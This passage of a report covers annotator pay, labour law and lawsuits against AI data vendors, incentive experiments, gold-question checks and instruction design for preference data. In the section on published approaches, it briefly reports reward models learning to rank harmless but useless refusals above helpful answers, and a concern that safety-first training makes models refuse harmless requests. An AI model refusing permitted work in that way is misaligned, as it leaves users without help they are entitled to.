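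If the annotator in the $30 example were an employee and all 15 unpaid hours counted as working time, the consequences would depend on the jurisdiction. US federal law applies the minimum wage to average hourly pay over the week. $600 for 35 hours is well above $7.25 an hour, so the employer would meet the federal minimum. California doesn't allow this averaging and requires at least the minimum wage, $16.90 in 2026, for every hour. The annotator would be owed another $253.50, which would raise the effective wage to $24.39 an hour.

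Overtime pay matters most when work is rushed. One worker told Dzieza about working 16 hours a day for several days in a row to produce documents for a simulated business. California employees generally earn one and a half times their normal rate after eight hours in a day and double after 12. At $30 an hour, an employee would earn $660 for a 16-hour day and a contractor would earn $480. The rules exempt some professionals, so an expert may not get overtime pay even as an employee.

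American contractors also pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare taxes, which an employer and employee would otherwise share. On the $600 week, a contractor owes about $85 and an employee about $46.

California decides who is an employee with the "ABC test", which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

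- A: the worker is free from its control, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

A vendor that sells annotations would find B hard to prove, even if its annotators choose their own hours. A requester such as a hospital, which needs comparisons for one project, may have a better argument on B but could still fail on A if it sets shifts and monitors the work closely. Some licensed professions have exemptions, so a vendor may be able to treat annotators who are lawyers differently from the others.

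Vendors say contractor status gives people flexibility, and the union's report acknowledges that workers value flexible work. Companies can legally offer employees flexible hours too, though they may be less willing to let people come and go if they must pay for waiting time. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should bear the cost when there aren't enough tasks. Contractors bear it alone, whereas a vendor that has to pay employees while they wait has a reason to recruit fewer people and schedule the work better.

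### The cases against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

None of the three main disputes in the United States has produced a reported ruling on whether annotators are employees. The workers' claims about pay are allegations, and a settlement doesn't prove them.

The case against Scale AI is furthest along. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in a California court in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused pay when tasks ran past its time limits. A law firm's article, *San Francisco AI Startup Sued for Wage Theft and Worker Misclassification*, describes a second lawsuit alleging that Scale paid for five hours of a ten-hour day. If so, the effective wage was half the advertised rate.

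Scale denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which the court has preliminarily approved. King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, reports that the settlement covers people who worked for Scale as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. The firm sees the settlement as a sign that companies like Scale have difficulty passing the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

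WorkWhile, a staffing company for warehouse, hospitality and other gig work, agreed in 2024 to pay $1 million and convert its workers to employees in a court-approved settlement with the San Francisco City Attorney (*Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile*, 2024). The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a city attorney can use California law to obtain both compensation for past work and a change in how a gig company operates.

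Employee status doesn't solve every problem with unpaid time. Chloe Agape worked for Scale first as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary. In a May 2025 lawsuit, she alleged that the company's software failed to count meetings and calls, and that workers weren't paid for time beyond a task's allowance. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on the day she sued, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*, though that doesn't establish that the company obeyed the law. Scale said its teams work to ensure fair pay and that feedback from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive".

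Surge AI has faced a similar lawsuit in California since May 2025. The complaint accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying its annotators and so denying them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). It also accuses Surge of not paying for the extensive training and testing that people must complete before a project, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, had filed one against Scale a few months earlier.

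The lawsuit against Mercor, *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, began in federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. It alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor has not yet had to defend its classification in court, and in June it asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and often limited to one person's claim, so the dispute could end without a public decision about the other workers.

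Federal law is also becoming less useful to large groups of workers. Gibson Dunn's *FLSA Litigation and Regulatory Update*, written for employers, describes how courts have limited the notices that invite other workers to join a case. One federal appeals court held that the federal wage law offers no remedy for unpaid ordinary hours in a week that includes overtime. Even where federal law offers no remedy, state laws such as California's may require a requester to pay for the time.

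### The European directive and the ILO convention

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write its rules into national law. It covers platforms that organise work done in the EU, wherever the company is based, if they use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. An American vendor with annotators in Spain can therefore fall under it.

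The directive requires each country to presume that a person is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. This is less favourable to workers than the ABC test, which presumes employment without requiring evidence of control. National law also determines which facts count, so an annotator in Spain and one in Poland could be classified differently. For contracts already running on December 2, the presumption applies only from that date.

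The directive also gives self-employed annotators some protection. If an automated system contributes to a decision to refuse payment or suspend an account, the platform must explain the decision in writing. An annotator could find out why they weren't paid for a batch of comparisons. The directive doesn't set a minimum wage or give self-employed annotators a right to one.

On June 12, 2026, the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, a global treaty, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The convention covers platform workers whatever their legal status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the convention covers. The topics in the convention include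 pay, social security, automated management and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

The vote alone doesn't entitle any annotator to higher pay. *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (Garcia, 2026) explains that countries first have to ratify the convention and write its requirements into national law. The convention could eventually matter most where annotators have the weakest protection, but only if those countries ratify and enforce it. Until then, a requester that hires across borders has to check the law in each annotator's country. It can also set stricter terms in its own contracts, such as paid notice when a project ends early.

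## How pay, bonuses and checks change the labels

Pay affects who accepts the work, how fast they go, how carefully they make each comparison and whether they cheat. A requester who lumps these effects together as "quality" can easily pay for the wrong one. For example, a higher rate may fill a project sooner without making anyone read more closely.

### Who accepts the work, and how fast they do it

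Many crowdworkers say they refuse work below a certain rate. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) asked American workers on Mechanical Turk for the lowest hourly rate they would accept. Among 148 usable responses, the median was $12 and the average was $13.72. The survey paid about $15 an hour, so it probably missed workers who would not accept that rate.

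The pay people say they will accept can differ from the pay they do accept. In *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) offered workers on the same platform $2, $4, $6 or $8 to take part in a simulated election campaign that could take an hour. The places at each pay rate filled in about the same time, and the four groups differed in age, sex, ethnicity and politics no more than chance would explain.

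Respondents to Huang and colleagues' survey also warned that very high pay attracts spammers. One explained that people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before other workers take the rest. This is the workers' opinion, and the researchers didn't compare the quality of work at different pay rates. The problem also depends on workers competing for tasks, so a requester can pay well and avoid it by inviting screened annotators and reserving a fixed number of comparisons for each.

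Piece rates give people a reason to hurry, because someone who skims the answers earns more per hour than someone who reads them. Bai and colleagues thought this was one reason conversations were quicker on Mechanical Turk than on Upwork, where workers were paid by the hour. But the two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay. To compensate for delays outside workers' control, the researchers raised the rate when workers reported that some models were slow to answer, and often paid bonuses to people who ran into technical problems.

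Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but a vendor can bring it back by setting productivity quotas. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that a vendor that pays by the hour may still set such quotas, as a call centre does, to keep its prices low. A requester should ask how many comparisons an hour the vendor expects and what happens to workers who fall short.

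### Does more money buy more care?

In an early and influential experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) offered people different rates for tasks such as putting shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. People on higher rates did more tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggested that workers judge what a task is worth from the rate on offer, so those on a high rate don't feel generously paid.

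*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that extra money can buy more care on some tasks. The researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 each to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. One group could earn another $1 by finding 75% as many mistakes as other workers had found. Another group learned, after accepting the task, that everyone in it would get the extra $1. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got only the $0.50. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra $1.

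The unconditional bonus probably worked because workers didn't consider their pay safe. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could reject work, which cost the worker the payment and damaged their record. When the researchers promised the $0.50 to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with this formula:

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

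Here q is the quality of the work, p the base payment, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept. If the base payment is guaranteed, P(base | q) equals 1 at every quality, so raising p gives the worker no extra reason to be careful.

Among workers in the experiment who could earn the conditional bonus, guaranteeing the base payment made no significant difference to the number of mistakes they found. A requester may therefore be able to promise base pay for honest work and encourage care with a bonus rather than fear of rejection.

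The bonus has to be large enough to notice and possible to earn. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered. Requiring workers to find 75% of the total that others found improved the work, but requiring 100% did not reliably improve it, perhaps because some people gave up.

Bonuses made little difference to how accurately people transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, and listening longer apparently didn't help people understand the accents. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning people can do it better by trying harder. They suggest running a pilot at fixed pay and checking whether people who take longer do better work.

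Higher pay probably improves some comparisons more than others. An annotator who spends longer can check a date or test a piece of code, but after reading two poems twice, they have little more to learn about which one they like. Paying more for comparisons that depend on taste may earn goodwill without improving the labels.

Andersen and Lau's experiment is the closest of these to preference data, because voters had no right answer to find. The Democratic candidate for executive office won between 63% and 68% of the vote at every pay rate, and attention did not vary consistently with pay. With fewer than 100 people at each rate, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of well over ten percentage points. Andersen and Lau also seem to have posted the rates on different days, which could have affected who took part.

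Changing a bonus partway through may matter more than its size. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a performance bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, effort and quality rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A requester that cuts the bonus between batches could therefore get worse comparisons than if it had offered the lower amount from the start.

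### A careful reader or a coin

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies Cai and Li's model of chatbot users to paid annotators. In this model, an annotator is careful on each comparison with probability θ (Cai and Li's η) and otherwise picks one of the two responses at random.

Suppose an annotator answers carefully with probability θ = 0.6 and otherwise flips a coin. On a gold question with a certain answer, the annotator is right 80% of the time, 60% through care and 20% through luck. On a pair that careful readers split 80 to 20, the preferred answer gets 68% of the choices, 48% from careful reading and 20% from coin flips. The score gap that best fits the data is the log-odds, which falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

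The table compares these coin flips with the habit of picking the longer answer whenever the annotator isn't careful. A is the shorter answer, and the log-odds are in brackets.

| Careful readers who prefer A | Recorded, with coin flips | Recorded, if careless choices go to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (4.60) | 79.4% (1.35) | 59.4% (0.38) |
| 80% (1.39) | 68% (0.75) | 48% (−0.08) |
| 55% (0.20) | 53% (0.12) | 33% (−0.71) |

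Coin flips shrink the largest gaps the most. At θ = 0.6, the recorded split between two answers can't exceed 80 to 20, however bad one of them is. If 99% of careful readers reject an answer as dangerous, the recorded split is about the same as when careful annotators alone divide 80 to 20 over a matter of taste.

Random carelessness also makes each comparison less informative. When two answers are closely matched, the information in a comparison is proportional to θ², so about 2.8 comparisons at θ = 0.6 provide as much information as one fully careful comparison. A requester could therefore pay up to 2.8 times as much per comparison for full care without spending more for the same information. Buying more careless comparisons makes the estimate of the recorded split more precise but doesn't widen the gap. A requester who knows θ can correct for the carelessness, much as Christiano and colleagues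 did by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

### When careless choices favour one kind of answer

Picking the longer answer is worse than choosing at random because it can reverse a preference. In the table's second row, careful readers prefer the short answer by four to one, but the long one is chosen slightly more often in the data. More comparisons from the same annotators would only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking.

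An overall score on gold questions may not reveal whether an annotator sometimes guesses at random or picks the longer answer. If the longer answer is correct half the time, an annotator with θ = 0.6 who otherwise picks the longer answer scores 80%, as does one who otherwise flips a coin. But the first annotator gets 100% of the questions where the longer answer is correct and 60% of the others, while the second gets 80% of both. A requester should balance gold questions by length and score the two kinds separately. It can do the same for other likely shortcuts, such as choosing the answer on the left or the one with bullet points.

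### Base pay plus a bonus

Liu and colleagues analyse a contract in which every annotator gets a base payment and those who do well enough on n gold questions also get a bonus. Annotators know the rule and weigh the chance of a bonus against the effort when choosing how careful to be.

The pass mark matters a lot when there are few gold questions. If there are ten and an annotator must get them all right, someone who is careful 60% of the time (θ = 0.6) has an 11% chance of passing, and someone who is careful 95% of the time has only a 78% chance. Allowing one mistake raises these chances to 38% and 98%.

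Liu and colleagues compare the contract with an ideal arrangement in which the company can see how careful each annotator is. They prove that, under the best contract that still induces the desired level of care, the variance of the pass-or-fail result is Θ(1/√(n log n)), where n is the number of gold questions. This means that, for large n, the variance stays within constant multiples of 1/√(n log n). The company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks at the same rate. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts 1/√(n log n) by about 58%, so the loss falls by a little over half.

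In ordinary statistical testing, errors fall much faster, exponentially as the sample grows. The rates differ because annotators respond to the test. As it becomes more accurate, an annotator can save effort by staying just above the pass mark and still expect the bonus. The company then has to distinguish people very close to the pass mark, which is difficult even with many questions.

Paying in proportion to the score works better in theory. A requester could pay $0.20 for each correct gold question instead of $2 for getting all ten right, so one mistake would cost the annotator $0.20 rather than the whole bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that with n checks, the loss under such a contract shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to about a quarter. The theorems assume that annotators dislike financial risk and respond rationally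 to the contract. They also apply to large n, so they don't show which scheme is better with ten questions.

### Choosing gold questions

Liu and colleagues use their model to derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be certain, because a careful annotator can fail a question on which reasonable people disagree. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, or annotators will be careful only when they recognise a test. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

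To find gold questions, they run an existing reward model on the comparisons and pick the pairs on which it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. People can then review the candidates, which is important because a reward model that favours long answers will be most certain about pairs in which the better-looking answer is also longer. Gold questions chosen this way would also reward people for favouring long answers.

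Liu and colleagues asked 90 annotators on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers to each of nine questions. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence stating which answer to select.

| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong | Difference |
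|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told annotators what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better and worse annotators more clearly, as Liu and colleagues predicted. But the evidence is thin, with 45 people in each group and seven questions to measure accuracy. The instructed questions could also contradict the task. One required annotators to select an answer full of advice on hurting a former partner through social media. The main instructions were to choose the safer answer, so anyone who followed them would have failed the check.

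The people who failed were still right 81% of the time on the other questions. Someone with that accuracy has about a 66% chance of getting two gold questions right, so two questions can't reliably identify less careful annotators. Because the experiment offered everyone a bonus, it shows which questions are better at finding careful people, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Checks that don't need gold questions

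A requester can also have an expert repeat some of each annotator's comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many the expert would need to repeat to distinguish highly careful annotators from less careful ones. On three of four preference datasets, the number was roughly 100 to 500 per annotator, because many pairs had no clear winner. If an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to repeat between a tenth and a half of them for a weekly check.

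They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. In their model, the chance of a match is:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

Here δ measures how much a careful person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. If careful people never change their minds (δ = 0), an annotator with θ = 0.6 matches 80% of the time and a fully careful one 100% of the time. This check is attractive for preference data because it doesn't penalise unusual tastes.

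Repeating pairs to check annotators works less well when preferences are unstable. In the small study described earlier, ten people repeated their choices only 68% of the time after three days. If fully careful annotators match at that rate, an annotator with θ = 0.6 would match about 61% of the time, and telling the two kinds of annotator apart would take hundreds of repeated pairs. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would match every time and appear perfectly careful. Repeated pairs therefore work best alongside gold questions balanced by length.

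Another option is to pay people for predicting what others will choose. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports that workers were more accurate when paid this way. That is useful when a question has a correct answer, but it could ruin a dataset meant to record differences of opinion. If 80% of people prefer answer A and everyone knows it, the other 20% earn more by also choosing A.

### From pay to reward models

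None of these pay experiments trained a reward model on the resulting labels, so the case that better pay produces better reward models is indirect. Ho and colleagues showed that money can buy more careful work on some tasks, and studies cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues found that noisier preference data led to worse language models. These findings don't show how much a reward model would improve if a requester raised pay from $12 to $18 an hour.

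A direct test would recruit annotators at one advertised rate and then randomly assign them to different pay schemes, so that the schemes couldn't affect who joined. For example, all could earn at least $18 an hour, with some also getting a fixed supplement and others a bonus for gold questions. Every group would judge the same pairs. The researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices and compare the models on questions with verified answers and on preferences from a separate group of careful readers.

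Such a trial would need many more people than the Prolific experiment. If a bonus raised θ from 0.6 to 0.7, accuracy on gold questions would rise from 80% to 85%. Detecting that change reliably would take at least ninety people per scheme answering ten gold questions each, or about 900 answers, and more if some annotators are consistently better than others. A laboratory that spends millions on comparisons could easily afford this.

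### Annotators who use AI

A higher piece rate or a bonus also gives workers more reason to have a chatbot do the work. The best-known estimate, from Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) as reported by Huang and colleagues, is that 33% to 46% of workers used language models for a summarisation task on Mechanical Turk. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the study measured writing, which takes more effort than choosing between two answers, on a platform that has since closed.

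The Community Alignment project removed more than 350 people in 2025 for several reasons, including apparent use of AI. This figure is a more recent but rougher indication of how many people use AI, because it includes those removed for other reasons and leaves out anyone the researchers didn't catch.

An annotator who copies a chatbot's choices can appear to do excellent work. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models at judging whether one text was factually consistent with another. GPT-4 gave the same answer under different instructions 85% of the time, while Mechanical Turk workers agreed with one another 60.5% of the time. If many annotators secretly used the same chatbot, agreement would rise and the requester might think its training of annotators had worked.

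The chatbot's preferences would then enter the data as if they were human. Suppose people split 80 to 20 in favour of answer A, and three in ten annotators use a chatbot that always picks B. The share of recorded choices for A falls to 56%, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.24. If the chatbot always picks A instead, the share rises to 86% and the gap to 1.82. Like picking the longer answer, this is a shared bias that more data won't correct. The requester also overpays, since Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from a model cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones.

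Gold questions are a weak defence against annotators who use chatbots. Liu and colleagues recommend questions on which a reward model is most certain, and a good chatbot will probably answer most of these correctly. A bonus for passing could then reward annotators for using one.

Written explanations provide more to examine. Huang and colleagues found that required free-text answers were the easiest way to spot spam in their survey, but warned that this would become harder as text generators improved. They suggested also using AI-text detectors to flag suspect answers. But a detector can't show who made the choice, because someone may choose honestly and use a chatbot to tidy up the explanation, especially when writing in a second language.

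Workers can also easily get around minimum times. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers said that when a task had a minimum time, they spent the extra minutes on other things.

A requester could instead look for annotators whose choices match a chatbot's unusually often. It would collect pairs on which people disagree but popular chatbots usually pick the same answer. If annotators generally side with the chatbots on 60% of these pairs, someone who does so on 48 out of 50 deserves a closer look. That person might just prefer the answers that chatbots pick, so the next step should be a conversation or a supervised session rather than automatic dismissal. Some uses of AI, such as translating a phrase or finding a source, may also be legitimate, so annotators need to know before they start which uses the project allows.

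### Rejecting work fairly

Workers who did nothing wrong can still have their work rejected. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of workers said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. About 40% said a requester's approval rate influenced how much effort they put in, and 36% said it influenced whether they started a task. A requester who rejects too freely may lose careful workers as well as careless ones.

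Rejecting bad work doesn't guarantee good labels. Nahum and colleagues reviewed every Mechanical Turk answer by hand, rejected the bad ones and sent those examples to other workers. Agreement was still close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). These workers had met only minimal entry requirements, so better screening and training might have helped more than further rejections.

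Gold questions with debatable answers make unfair rejections common. Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators, of whom 950 are careful 95% of the time and 50 click at random. Anyone who gets three or more of ten gold questions wrong fails. If every gold answer is certain, about 47 of the random clickers fail, along with one or two careful people. If one careful reader in ten disagrees with each gold answer, about 103 careful people fail, more than two-thirds of everyone who fails.

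To be fair to annotators, a project should tell them before they start how it checks their work, how many mistakes it allows and what happens if they make more. After a poor result, it should warn them and give them a chance to improve before removing their access, unless there is clear evidence of fraud.

They should also get a specific reason, because an honest person can't correct or dispute a reason as vague as "low quality." The requester can show them some of the questions they got wrong and then retire those questions, since annotators may share the answers. In the European Union, the law described earlier already requires platforms to explain in writing what part an automated system played in a refusal to pay.

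Someone who didn't write the gold questions should hear appeals within a stated time. If an appeal reveals a bad question, the requester should correct the result for everyone who failed because of it, including those who didn't appeal. The requester should also review any question that many otherwise accurate annotators get wrong, even if nobody appeals.

The requester can leave a person's comparisons out of the training data and still pay for their time. In the example with debatable gold questions, withholding the $42 session payment from everyone who failed would save about $6,300, but about $4,300 of that would be pay lost by careful people. Paying everyone who failed would cost about $2,000 more than paying only the careful people among them, which is less than 5% of the $42,000 payroll. The requester can then refuse payment only when it can prove fraud.

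## Writing the instructions and what they do to the labels

Better pay can persuade annotators to read two answers carefully, but they still have to know what makes one answer better. They learn this from the requester's instructions, which include the criteria, examples and rules for hard cases. If the instructions favour the wrong quality, careful annotators will produce the wrong labels more reliably than careless ones.

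### What the instructions have to settle

Two answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once. If the requester doesn't explain how to weigh these, each annotator will decide for themselves, and the training record won't show how they did it. Most projects need a rule for each of the following.

| Question | A possible rule | What can happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standard applies? | "Choose the answer you would want", or "Apply these criteria even if you disagree" | Some people give their own taste and others guess the requester's |
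| Which criteria count, and in what order? | Accuracy, then usefulness, then style | Each annotator picks an order |
| What if the answers seem equal? | Press "no preference" | People click at random or take the longer answer |
| Should annotators check facts? | Look up any number, name or link that matters to the answer | Most people trust the confident answer |
| How long should a comparison take? | About three minutes, with extra time paid | People guess what speed is safe |
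| How do the rules apply in practice? | Six worked examples, including close calls | People read the same words differently |
| Where can annotators ask? | A chat room, with every ruling copied into the instructions | People invent private rules |

Ties need more thought than they usually get. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer answer A, 10% prefer B and 60% see no difference. If the requester throws the ties away, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the reward model learns a score gap of 1.10. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A gets 60% and the gap is 0.41. Anthropic's 2022 annotators marked near-ties with the middle buttons of the scale. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so a pair that most people found equal could enter the data as a clear win.

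### Three published approaches

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote long definitions and an order of priority. It told the annotators who evaluated the finished models that a helpful answer is clear, doesn't ramble and addresses the question the user meant to ask. They had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

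However, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first in the comparisons that trained the reward model. Its researchers worried that a model trained to put safety first by refusing requests might also refuse harmless ones. Evaluators thus judged the finished model by a different standard from the one used to train the reward model. A bad score on truthfulness may therefore reflect the priorities in the annotators' instructions.

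Bai and colleagues largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a wide range of opinions would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But they did provide some guidance. A short pop-up linked to a longer page of examples, where Anthropic warned that its models invented websites and statistics, and asked annotators to check facts. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic told annotators never to reward an exact price, because the model couldn't look one up.

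Even so, annotators often preferred answers with broken links. Some may never have opened the longer page, and those on piece rates earned nothing extra for checking.

Anthropic's data also shows that the question annotators are asked can strongly affect a reward model. Annotators who were trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the *more harmful* of two replies, while the others picked the more helpful one. Reward models trained mainly for harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting helpfulness, and vice versa. A refusal can be harmless but useless, so a model that has learned to score refusals highly will often rank them above helpful answers. The two groups also made different kinds of request, so the question isn't the only cause. Training on both kinds of data together largely solved the problem.

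For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked people for their personal preferences because they wanted to record how people differ. Such instructions can be short, since people don't need rules to know which answer they like. The researchers treat the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and don't suggest that a model should follow every preference in the data. Someone still has to decide which ones a model should act on.

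### One pair, two labels

Suppose a user asks how American presidential elections work. Answer A explains in three fluent paragraphs how each state chooses electors and why the winner usually takes all of a state's votes, but it wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. Answer B gives the correct numbers in a single sentence: "Each state chooses electors, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win."

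Under OpenAI's rules for training data, an annotator would probably choose A, because it explains much more and helpfulness comes first. Under the rules for evaluation, the same annotator should choose B. The exception doesn't apply, even though A may be much more helpful and the subject isn't high-stakes, because getting the winning number wrong is more than a slight error. If A's only mistake were a misspelt name, the exception would apply and the annotator would choose A under both sets of rules.

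Some annotators would choose B even if helpfulness came first, because they consider a wrong number unhelpful. The instructions should therefore specify whether an error also counts against helpfulness.

All of this assumes that the annotator notices the error. Changing the order of the criteria doesn't affect the choices of annotators who think both answers are correct. If only 30% of annotators check the numbers, 70% will choose A even when the instructions put accuracy first, and the reward model will score A higher by 0.85. If 90% check, it will score B higher by 2.20. If checking takes two minutes, it adds 60 cents to the cost of a comparison at $18 an hour, and a requester that wants accurate labels has to pay for that time.

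The pair is based on the worst of the three mistakes described earlier, in which Anthropic's reward model scored a misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance.

Mixing labels collected under the two sets of instructions can erase the preference. If 80% of annotators choose A under one version and 20% under the other, an equal mixture splits 50 to 50. The reward model then learns to score the two answers equally, even though 80% of annotators agreed on the better answer under each version. Every comparison should therefore include the version number of the instructions used.

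### How much annotators decide for themselves

No set of rules covers every pair of responses. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each comparison as a small act of interpretation, in which the annotator must work out what the user wants, decide which principles apply and settle any conflict between them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom to interpret "alignment discretion" and try to measure it.

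The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a public consultation called Collective Constitutional AI, whose organisers had written them to start the discussion. They then asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. This sorted the pairs into three groups. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if some favour one answer and some the other, as when advice to take an aspirin is more helpful but advice to see a doctor shows more respect for experts. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either answer. Conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs in the two datasets studied, Anthropic's harmlessness data and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

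When the principles agreed, annotators still went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. It is too harsh to call these choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do. The annotators never saw the 21 principles, and Anthropic had told its annotators to use their own judgement. The principles can also "agree" when only one of them favours an answer, so an annotator who chose the other answer may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list.

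Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's readings may also be wrong. On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 15.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3%, while GPT-4o disagreed with them less than 1% of the time. Part of the annotators' 28.9% is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o in particular. The figure is better evidence that loose instructions give annotators a lot of discretion than that annotators use that discretion badly.

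The method helps check whether annotators follow the order of priority in the instructions. For each pair of principles, a requester counts how often annotators side with each one when the two conflict. Suppose "be helpful" and "refer to experts" favour different answers in 50 comparisons, and annotators choose the helpful answer in 35. If the instructions put caution first, annotators went against that order in 70% of these comparisons. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or obedient, though they didn't side with any principle every time.

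For each pair of answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators recorded which was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how much weight they carried in each set of choices. The ranking for "better" put 25.6% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the ranking for "more helpful", and 32.1% in the opposite order from the ranking for "safer". The researchers conclude that people who hear "better" think mainly of helpfulness, but the gap between the two figures is smaller than its margin of error and could be due to chance. Both narrower questions still produced a different ranking from "better", so a requester shouldn't assume that one question can stand in for another.

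### Changing the question or training the annotator

Random assignment gives stronger evidence, because it lets researchers change one part of the instructions at a time. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple video game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid and chose one clip from each pair. The vehicle lost one point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

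People can judge such clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points (the "partial return"), or they can ask how far the decisions fell short of the best available (the "regret"). Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves towards the destination and finds no coins, for a total of −3. The first vehicle has the higher partial return, but it must now drive back, so its detour loses four points in the long run.

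If people judge by points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, that they choose the first vehicle. If they judge by decisions, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or 2%. A reward model that assumes one way of judging when people use the other will learn the wrong rewards from their choices.

The researchers tried three ways to make people judge as the algorithm assumed they would. They showed the relevant number beside each clip, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They replaced it with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to make people judge by points, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make them judge by decisions.

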